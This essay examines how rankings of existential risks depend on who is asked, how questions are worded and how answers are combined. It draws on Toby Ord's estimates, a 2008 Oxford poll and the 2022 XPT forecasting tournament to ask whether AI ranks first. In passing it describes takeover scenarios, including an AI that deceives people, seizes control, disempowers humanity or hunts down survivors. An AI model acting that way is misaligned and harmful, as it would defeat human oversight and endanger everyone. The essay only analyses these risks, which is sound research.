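# Does AI Stay First? How Rankings of Existential Risks Depend on Who Is Asked, How They Are Asked and How Answers Are Combined

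## What it means to rank AI first, and how a ranking can fail

Existential risk research is a small academic field that studies dangers that could end human history or permanently ruin it. These usually include asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, natural or engineered pandemics, and artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers can use recorded observations to estimate the risk from some natural dangers. Astronomers, for instance, have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids wider than a kilometre and can put a bound on the chance of a collision this century. No such record exists for human-made dangers, so researchers rely on judgement. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, acknowledges that the resulting estimates involve some guesswork.

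AI is on the list mainly because developers could build a system that plans better than people do and then lose control of it. The system could pursue goals such as reshaping the Earth's environment, regardless of whether anyone survives. Many AI scientists take this scenario seriously, while many others think it highly unlikely.

Several published tables of these judgements put AI first, including the one in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. These tables imply the claim under test, that AI is the most likely source of existential catastrophe, usually over the next hundred years or so. Because the claim is only about order, someone who ranks AI first may put the chance that it causes human extinction at one in a thousand, while someone who puts that chance at one in ten may rank nuclear war higher. In a 2023 open letter, many leading AI scientists called for the world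 to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not rank the three.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and catastrophe

Which danger comes first depends on the outcome people have in mind, and the literature uses at least three.

The narrowest is extinction, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, defined as a human population below 5,000. The contest also covered a milder outcome, catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humans die within five years, or over 800 million people at today's population. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post about the contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts whether anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity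 but took decades.

A disaster that barely counts as a catastrophe leaves some seven billion people alive, more than a million times as many as the extinction line allows. Nuclear war falls between the two lines. One modelling team that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail, though another team expects much less smoke. Even the worse figure leaves billions of survivors, and ÓhÉigeartaigh considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* offers a rough guess that extinction becomes more likely than survival once the population falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people.

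So one danger can rank above another as a cause of catastrophe but below it as a cause of extinction. In the XPT, as Rose Hadshar reports in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put nuclear war ahead of AI as a cause of catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%) and AI ahead of nuclear war as a cause of extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). These rankings are consistent, because the chance of extinction from a source is the chance that it causes a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone. In an invented example, a war with a 4% chance of happening and a 1% chance of then killing nearly everyone gives a 0.04% chance of extinction. An AI disaster half as likely, but with a 20% chance of killing nearly everyone, gives 0.4%, which is ten times higher.

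Existential catastrophe, the third outcome, covers human extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. To show why a definition limited to extinction is too narrow, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, makes rebellion impossible and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everybody. If only extinction counted, the catastrophe would be the eruption, even though the regime had already done most of the damage. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds the examples of a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, and climate change that greatly and permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

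The wider definition can raise the estimate for any danger that leaves people alive but stuck. This includes both an AI that takes control without killing anyone and a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers, so nobody can say in advance which estimate would rise more. The definition's boundary is also unclear. Cotton-Barratt and Ord ask what to call a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. They redefine existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of *expected* value, which makes the regime a catastrophe on the day it takes power, even if people later escape. Greaves raises a complication that applies only to takeover by a successor. If AI replaced humans and was itself intelligent and sentient, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Two respondents who expect the same future could therefore give different answers about AI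 but the same answer about asteroids.

The ranking also depends on the question's deadline. Nuclear arsenals already exist, whereas the AI scenario most closely tied to extinction requires a system that can out-plan humanity. AI is therefore more likely to rank below other risks if the deadline is 2030 than if it is 2100.

### The level of an estimate and its rank

An estimate's level is its size, and its rank is its place among the other estimates. Levels in this field are almost impossible to check. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a domain where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Ranks seem to avoid this problem, because some errors in level don't change the order. Suppose the true chance of risk A is 2% and that of risk B is 0.5%.

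| What happens to the answers | Risk A | Risk B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the true values) | 2% | 0.5% | A, by a factor of 4 |
| Everyone multiplies both by five | 10% | 2.5% | A, by a factor of 4 |
| Everyone adds one percentage point to both | 3% | 1.5% | A, by a factor of 2 |
| Nobody will go below 5% | 5% | 5% | Neither |
| Everyone multiplies B alone by five | 2% | 2.5% | B |

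Multiplying every risk by the same number preserves both their order and their ratios. Adding the same amount to every risk also preserves the order, but it shrinks the ratios, especially when the true values are small. If the true values are 0.01% and 0.0001%, adding one percentage point to each turns a hundredfold lead into one where the larger risk is only about 1% larger than the other, and a small further error could reverse them. A floor under the answers is worse because it erases the order of the risks below it. An error can reverse two risks only if it affects them differently, as in the last row.

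Psychologists have found both kinds of error in judgements about ordinary causes of death. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) found that people overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, which compresses the scale but can leave the order unchanged. They also found that people exaggerate some causes and play down others that are equally frequent. This second bias, which comes partly from how often people hear about a cause and how easily they remember it, can change the order.

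In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked laypeople how deadly various causes of death were, using four formally equivalent ways of answering. The absolute estimates differed enormously between the four, but the orderings were similar and fairly close to the order in public health statistics. This is encouraging for rankings, but it doesn't necessarily extend to existential risks. People know others who have had cancer or car accidents, which gives them something stable to rank, and nobody has comparable experience of human extinction.

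### Whom to ask, how to ask, how to average

To rank risks, a researcher has to choose whom to ask, how to word the questions, and how to combine the answers into one figure per risk. Each choice can introduce an error that affects the figure for AI but not the others.

The respondents in this literature come from five groups, some of which have easily confused names. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI might do harm and how to prevent it. AI researchers are a much larger group who build or study AI systems of any kind. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many of them are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Domain experts work on the risk in question, so a nuclear expert is a domain expert on nuclear war but not on AI. Superforecasters are generalists who have been highly accurate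 in short-range forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. The fifth group is the general public.

It is not obvious whether to prefer specialists or superforecasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used specialists because the questions needed technical knowledge. It acknowledges that their probabilities may be less well calibrated than forecasters', so events they call 10% likely may happen more or less often than one time in ten. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that even skilled forecasters are limited in predicting rare or unprecedented events.

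A ranking also depends on who chooses to respond. The 2026 study warns that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people who answer differ systematically from the group they are supposed to represent. It can change the order of a ranking because a sample with many people who chose their careers out of fear of AI could overstate the risk from AI without similarly overstating the risk from volcanoes.

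Wording covers more than the choice between percentages and odds. Someone has to draw up the list of risks, and the list itself affects who wins. AI could help a terrorist design a pathogen. If respondents book the resulting pandemic under AI, AI rises and pandemics fall, with no change in anybody's beliefs about the world. Splitting works the same way. Pandemics at 3% beat AI at 2%, until the questionnaire divides them into natural and engineered at 1.5% each and AI moves into first place. (Those figures are invented too.)

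The two most common ways of averaging answers, the mean and the median, can produce different rankings. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size. If four people put one risk at 1% and a fifth puts it at 50%, its mean is 10.8% and its median is 1%. A second risk that all five put at 5% would then rank below the first by mean but above it by median. Answers about existential risk often differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so one very high answer can supply most of the mean.

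### Why the risks have to appear in the same survey

Much of the best-known evidence on AI risk comes from surveys about AI alone. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The answers estimate how large the risk is, but they can't show how respondents would rank it, because the extinction questions didn't ask about any other danger. A respondent who answers 5% for AI might put nuclear war at 0.1% or at 10%, and the survey results would be the same.

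If a missing nuclear estimate is borrowed from another source, the two numbers being compared come from different people who answered different questions, perhaps with different deadlines and outcomes in mind. Each of these differences affects the estimate for only one of the risks. Even the answer scale can have this effect. *Accidents, Disease, and the Greenhouse Effect* reports an experiment in which students estimated future sea-level rise and, separately, flooding, on scales with a high or a low range. A higher range raised the estimates for that question without changing those for the other.

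In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum had people judge how large a number was. One group saw only 9 and another saw only 221, and the first group rated its number larger. The usual explanation was that each number called up its own comparison set, small numbers for 9 and three-digit numbers for 221. If so, a person asked only about AI might silently compare it with other technologies, and a person asked only about war might compare it with other wars. *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) rejects that explanation and traces the effect to the original 1–10 scale and the instructions. Probabilities are not ratings out of ten, so the mismatch between people and questions is a better reason to ask about risks together.

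The cleanest evidence is a within-person comparison, which compares one respondent's estimates for several risks. Someone who is pessimistic about everything gives higher estimates for every risk, so much of that pessimism cancels out in the comparison. Published medians do not provide such a comparison, even when every respondent rated every risk, because the median for each risk may come from a different person. An example with three invented respondents shows the problem.

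| | Risk A | Risk B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 1% | 2% | B |
| Second respondent | 3% | 4% | B |
| Third respondent | 10% | 0.5% | A |
| Median | 3% | 2% | A |

Two of the three think B more likely, yet a table of medians puts A on top. A careful reader would want both facts.

Asking about all the risks together does not solve every problem. The 2026 expert study compared 24 kinds of AI risk in one questionnaire, but its write-up cautions that respondents may find a severe outcome easier to picture for some risks, such as security threats, than for gradual social change. A war, for example, is easier to picture than gradual disempowerment by machines.

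### What people do with the order

Governments, foundations and researchers have limited money and attention, and they act on some belief about which dangers are greater, whether or not they write it down. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that explicit numbers at least let people see where they disagree. He grants that the numbers may be too high or too low, but still thinks it is important to record how they compare with each other.

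Still, the most probable risk should not necessarily get the most money. Hadshar notes that if AI risk were completely intractable, its size would make no difference to what anyone should do. In the earlier example, risk A was 2% and risk B was 0.5%. If a grant could remove either a hundredth of A or a tenth of B, it would reduce risk by 0.02 percentage points in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so the money should go to B. Existing spending also matters, so the XPT organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, how to assign 100 new researchers, and how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on preventing catastrophe. A person could sensibly favour AI with the $10,000, because they think others neglect it, and nuclear war with the $50 billion.

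The risks are not independent either. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that a civilisation which has avoided nuclear war and pandemics will have more resources and better coordination to deal with any threat of human extinction. If so, some of the money spent on lower-ranked risks also helps protect against the top-ranked one.

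## Estimates from people who study existential risk

The best-known ranking with AI at the top comes from one person's best guesses. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with humanity's) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
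| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

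Ord explained the figures in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020). He called them subjective and did not expect his evidence to compel anyone to accept them. He published them because readers can't tell whether a "serious" risk means one in a million or one in ten. The figures allow for the precautions he expects people to take. If the world carried on mostly ignoring these dangers, he would put the total at 1 in 3.

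### How Ord reached his figures

For AI and for nuclear war, Ord multiplied two guesses.

| | Chance that it happens this century | Chance that it then destroys humanity's potential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more intelligent than humanity | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

AI's figure is ten times higher at each step, and so a hundred times higher overall. The 50% matches surveys in which both AI experts and the public gave roughly even odds. Ord had less evidence for the 20%. He argues that humans control the Earth's future because of their intelligence and ability to work together, so they could lose that control to something more intelligent. He adds that the researchers trying to align AI with human values find the task extremely difficult.

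Ord had expected to give nuclear war a higher figure. He lowered it partly because scientists now working on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause, do not suggest that it would kill everyone. He also couldn't see why industrial society would collapse in a place like New Zealand. Much of the risk remaining in his estimate comes from things nobody has modelled. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter, and future arsenals could be far larger than today's.

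For both nuclear winter and AI, Ord relies partly on the people who work on the risk, but their opinions are not equally informative. People who study nuclear winter and people who work on AI alignment are both more likely than most to fear the worst. It is therefore reassuring that the nuclear winter researchers don't expect extinction, while the pessimism of those who work on alignment is weaker evidence.

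For pandemics, Ord starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived about 2,000 centuries, which would be extremely unlikely if natural dangers carried even a 1% risk of extinction per century. No such record covers engineered pathogens. A natural virus evolves to spread and kills its host only incidentally, whereas a person designing a weapon may want to kill as many people as possible. Ord thinks more of the 1 in 30 risk comes from individuals and small groups than from states, because biotechnology is becoming easier to use. He admits that he left out quite a lot of what he thinks could go wrong, to avoid giving anyone ideas, so outsiders can't fully check his estimate.

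Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, noticed that Ord tends to give higher estimates to dangers with less precedent. Ord agreed, explaining that a long record without disaster is evidence that a risk is low, and that there is no such record for advanced AI. Koehler objected that, on this reasoning, people should worry most about dangers they haven't thought of. Ord replied that there also has to be some positive reason for concern. For AI, he cites the analogy with human intelligence and the argument that a system pursuing a goal could have reasons to deceive people and take control from them.

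The disagreement is about which probability to start from when there is little data. Someone who gives any unprecedented disaster a tiny probability until others prove the danger is real will rank AI low. Ord rejects that starting point because he sees no reason to be nearly certain that humans would stay in charge. He concedes that his large, uncertain estimates are the ones that new evidence could change most.

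### How firm Ord's order is

Ord warns in the caption to his table that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Dividing his AI estimate by three makes it equal to his estimate for engineered pandemics. In the interview he went further and said that an estimate of 2% for AI would not be very different from his own. Using 2% and leaving the rest of his table unchanged would put engineered pandemics above AI. AI's lead over nuclear war is much more secure. If the AI estimate were three times too high and the nuclear estimate three times too low, AI would still be about 11 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

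Ord's ranking also includes catastrophes that people might survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the 1 in 10 as the likelihood of extinction from unaligned AI, but Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he wasn't claiming AI was an extinction risk. He thinks an AI system might keep people alive because it found them interesting, but give them no say over their future. If every engineered pandemic counted in his 1 in 30 estimate killed everyone, AI would be the more likely cause of extinction only if more than a third of AI catastrophes did too.

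In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord described how the risks had changed but gave no new figures. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because the world was no longer heading for the worst emissions scenario. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and he expected arsenals to grow again. He found the changes in pandemic and AI risk mixed. On AI, language models were not inherently agents, so the scenario he had emphasised in his book did not directly apply to them, but the largest technology companies had begun racing each other. He thought none of the estimates had moved far. Nuclear risk would have had to rise a hundredfold to match his figure for AI.

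### The 2008 Oxford poll

ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that Ord's total of 1 in 6 is close to the 19% from an earlier poll. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. Their report does not give the number of people who answered. These were the median answers:

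| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
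| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes together | – | – | 19% |

AI tied for first as a cause of extinction with weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom. As a cause of a million deaths, it came seventh out of eight. It reached the top only for extinction because its median estimate was the same for extinction as for a billion deaths, while the estimate for nuclear war fell to a tenth and the estimate for natural pandemics to a hundredth. Participants as a group seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

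The tie also depends on how the organisers divided the list. They gave nanotechnology two rows, for weapons and accidents, and AI only one. Adding the two nanotechnology medians gives 5.5%, which puts it ahead of AI, though adding medians is only a rough guide. The category of all wars overlaps with nuclear war and could overlap with others, since an army might use nanotechnology weapons or an engineered virus.

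Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the results with caution. They excluded blank answers, although some people might have left a row blank because they thought the chance was zero. If that happened more often for speculative technologies than for war, it would have inflated the two highest estimates. They also warn that dangers that come easily to mind may have seemed more likely.

In 2020, Ord included nanotechnology in a miscellaneous group of risks that he put at 1 in 50. He and the 2008 participants gave similar totals and ranked AI highest, but they disagreed about which other risks ranked near it.

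### Other comparisons

Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates includes several that do not fit Ord's order. In a 2015 report, Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the chance that various dangers would end human life or permanently destroy civilisation within a century. They gave nuclear war 0.005%, climate change 0.01% and AI a range from 0 to 10%. AI ranks last at the bottom of that range and first by a factor of a thousand at the top, so their figures do not determine its rank.

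In 2018, David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after global catastrophes, estimated a far greater danger from nuclear war than Ord does. He multiplied the annual chance of a full-scale nuclear war by the long-term damage it might do, and got an expected loss of about 0.29% of humanity's future potential per year. At a constant rate, that comes to about 25% over a century, more than Ord's figure for AI. He based the damage estimate on a survey he had sent to 31 researchers, seven of whom replied, including himself. Anders Sandberg's version of the same model gives 0.051% a year, or about 5% a century. Neither figure is strictly comparable with Ord's, because a war could reduce humanity's potential without destroying it.

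Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of The Precipice*, argues that Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics are much too high. According to Aird, Fodor put existential risk from one AI pathway at 0.05% and extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, but warned readers not to take either number very seriously. His AI estimate is 200 times lower than Ord's but 250 times higher than his own pandemic estimate, so he agrees with Ord that AI is the larger of the two dangers. His AI estimate is also below Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war, but that comparison mixes two people's judgements.

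Aird warns that many of the people in the database had probably seen each other's estimates or discussed the subject together. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Ord worked at the Oxford institute that published the 2008 poll.

ÓhÉigeartaigh also studies existential risk, but his review draws on specialists from other fields, many of whom doubt that the danger they study could cause extinction. Volcanologists are sceptical that a single eruption could do it. Physicists' estimates of the chance that one particle collider would cause a catastrophe ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered extinction from a bioweapon extremely unlikely, though they did not rule it out. Opinion on climate change is more divided. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill think the direct risk of extinction is very low, while Kemp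 and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases.

The review does not rank AI first. In a passage separate from his discussion of AI, ÓhÉigeartaigh suggests that the greatest direct risk of extinction may come from technologies nobody has developed yet. As a recent example of how new dangers appear, he describes a 2024 call by a group of biologists to halt work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life and which might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. Ord put the risk from unforeseen dangers at 1 in 30, but he told Wiblin and colleagues that he found it harder to explain why the figure wasn't higher than why it wasn't lower.

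There is still a good case for giving Ord's ranking some weight, because he studied all the dangers together and applied the same definition and deadline to each, which few specialists in a single risk have done. His table is a within-person comparison, but it covers only one person. The 2008 poll included more people, but its published medians don't show how many of them put AI first.

### Polls of the AI safety community

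Two later polls of people close to AI safety don't fill this gap. In a 2021 poll, 44 people working on long-term AI risk gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. This outcome is much broader than extinction, and the question covered only AI.

In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leading figures in existential risk and AI safety. Most attendees had already decided that these dangers deserve attention, and the published results cover only the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

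This question did not separate causes, so the answers can't be used to rank risks or to estimate the risk from AI alone. One respondent attributed most of their probability to indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

The organisers also asked where the field should direct more or fewer resources. On average, attendees slightly favoured putting fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI and clearly favoured putting more into preventing people from using AI to seize power. These answers are about where extra resources should go, so they don't rank the risks by probability either.

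## The 2022 tournament that asked the same people about every risk

The XPT comes much closer to comparing the risks fairly than Ord's table or the 2008 poll. The same 169 people forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war and natural disasters under one set of definitions and deadlines, and most of them also answered questions about disease.

Of the 169, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Hadshar swaps these totals, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.) The experts included about 30 AI specialists, 14 specialists in biological risk, at least 13 in nuclear weapons, and about 15 people who study existential risk in general. The institute does not claim that these experts represent their fields. It also surveyed about 480 college graduates, who took no part in the debates.

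### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had 59 questions, some about extinction and others about nearer or smaller events, such as the number of nuclear warheads in 2030. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants began by submitting their own forecasts. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate, and everyone forecast again individually. The published medians for AI and nuclear war come from the final stage.

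Each team also wrote up the best argument for its median, the arguments for a higher or lower figure, and any disagreements its members couldn't settle. The discussion was in writing and moved slowly. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, remembered being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waiting more than a week for a reply. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, thought the debate covered too many questions. The organisers asked him to concentrate on at least 15, and he would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Karger and colleagues found that, in the end, neither side moved the other much.

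Paying people for accurate forecasts of human extinction is difficult because nobody would be alive to collect if it happened. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own estimates and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and those whose predictions came closest got the best scores. This method rewards people for knowing their peers' opinions, which could differ from knowing the risk. The organisers also awarded separate prizes for well-argued rationales.

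The tournament's funders worried that debating how a pathogen might kill everyone could itself be dangerous, so the organisers kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament. They asked these questions in surveys before and after it, with no discussion or written reasons. The pathogen estimates therefore received none of the scrutiny given to the estimates for AI and nuclear war.

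### The median forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute published its results by risk. The nuclear figures below come from its *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the AI and natural disaster figures from Hadshar, and the pathogen figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. "Other experts" specialize in neither nuclear weapons nor existential risk in general.

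| Risk | Who answered | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
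| Nuclear weapons | General-risk experts | 1% | 3.08% | 7.24% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.7% |
| Nuclear weapons | Other experts | 1.4% | 4% | 8% | 0.01% | 0.071% | 0.19% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biology experts | – | – | 3% | – | – | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 1% | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Natural pathogens | Biology experts | – | – | 0.85% | – | – | 0.01% |
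| Other natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| All causes | Experts | – | – | 20% | – | – | 6% |

The superforecaster rows are the table's best evidence on ranking because the same 88 people estimated the risks from both AI and nuclear war. In their forecasts of risk by 2100, AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but nuclear war is nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe.

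Dividing each extinction median by the matching catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to end in extinction. The result is about 18% for AI, just under 2% for nuclear war, about 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.2% for natural pathogens. By their figures, an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to lead to extinction, which explains the reversal.

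Their teams' write-ups give some of the reasons. Many forecasters thought that killing even a tenth of humanity with nuclear weapons would take either many warheads aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter. Some ruled out terrorism because no terrorist group could plausibly get hundreds of weapons. Causing extinction would be far harder, because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands.

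AI might get round this problem by deliberately hunting down survivors, as Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten. Some of the forecasters doubted that it would, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. Others replied that an AI might kill even these people by making the Earth uninhabitable for reasons of its own, for instance by cooling it, or by using up resources that they need to live.

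The superforecasters also forecast smaller disasters. They gave a 4% chance that a single use of a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, compared with 0.5% for a nuclear catastrophe and 0.001% for extinction by the same date. For engineered pathogens by 2100, they gave a 4% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity, 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. Smaller disasters would need a separate ranking, because the probability of each risk falls at a different rate as the required death toll rises.

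### How the deadline changes the order

The next table divides the AI median by the nuclear median. A figure above 1 means AI comes first.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.1 | 3 | 5 |
| AI experts on AI, nuclear experts on nuclear war, catastrophe | 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AI experts on AI, nuclear experts on nuclear war, extinction | 1 | 9 | 5 |

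AI doesn't rank first in any of the forecasts for 2030. The superforecasters rated nuclear war ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by then and fifty times as likely to cause a catastrophe. They also ranked asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters above AI as a cause of extinction by 2030. Their median estimate for extinction from nuclear war is 74 times higher for 2100 than for 2030, while their median for extinction from AI is 3,800 times higher.

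The 2030 figures are so small that their order deserves little weight. The superforecasters' median is one in a million for AI extinction and one in 100,000 for nuclear extinction. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers' later review for the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that most of the existential risk forecasts for 2030 were very low. Humanity's survival to 2031 would provide almost no evidence about whether a risk had been one in a million or one in 100,000.

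Hadshar says that the superforecasters' AI extinction risk for 2050 and 2100 is roughly ten times their nuclear risk, and that Ord agrees with them on the ratios. Both statements overstate AI's lead among the superforecasters. Their medians differ by factors of three and five, whereas AI leads nuclear war by a factor of 100 in Ord's table. Ord and the superforecasters also disagree about which risk comes next. He puts engineered pathogens more than thirty times above nuclear war, while they put nuclear war about seven times above engineered pathogens. Ord's wider definition of the outcome could explain this reversal only if people are much more likely to survive an engineered pandemic in a permanently ruined state than to survive a nuclear war that way.

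The AI estimate depends heavily on whether and when anyone builds a sufficiently capable system. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or something with a comparable effect. Among those who answered this survey, the assumption raised the median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for AI experts.

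The fourfold increase may come partly or wholly from a change in the question. The original question was about extinction caused by AI, but the follow-up was about the probability of human extinction, with no cause named. The superforecasters had already given 1% for extinction from all causes in the main tournament, so those who read the follow-up literally could have answered 1% without thinking that AGI made any difference.

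### Pathogens and causes outside the list

In the superforecasters' ranking of risks, second place is less certain than first. According to Williams, their median estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fell by an order of magnitude between the first survey and the second. It must therefore have started near 0.1%, about level with or above their final nuclear figure of 0.074%. Some of the drop might reflect who answered, because all 89 superforecasters completed the first survey and only 73 completed the second. AI would still have ranked first with either pathogen figure.

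Disease comes closer to AI as a cause of catastrophe. The superforecasters gave 0.8% to engineered pathogens and 1% to natural ones. Each figure is less than half the 2.13% they gave AI, but Hadshar adds the two, and the total of 1.8% is not far below the AI figure. For natural disease, forecasters at least had a historical record to start from. Their teams mostly worked from a yearly chance of about 0.3% that an epidemic kills more than 1% of humanity, which comes to more than 20% by 2100. The superforecasters' median was only 3.63%, mainly because they expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to keep improving.

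The institute asked separately about extinction from any cause, and the superforecasters' median was 1%. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, both kinds of pathogen and other natural causes add up to 0.47%. The gap of 0.53 percentage points is larger than their median for AI. Medians don't have to add up, and the forecasters may never have checked whether theirs did, so the gap is weak evidence. Still, it is compatible with the superforecasters thinking that something outside the listed categories is the most likely cause of extinction. The catastrophe figures leave much less probability for unlisted causes, since the parts add up to 8% out of a total of 9%.

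### What the experts said

Summaries of the XPT often give a "domain expert" estimate for each risk by 2100: 3% for AI extinction, 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war. AI has the highest estimate, but each figure comes from a different group (29 AI experts, seven biology experts and 13 nuclear experts, respectively). Together, the figures therefore don't show how any one group ranks the risks.

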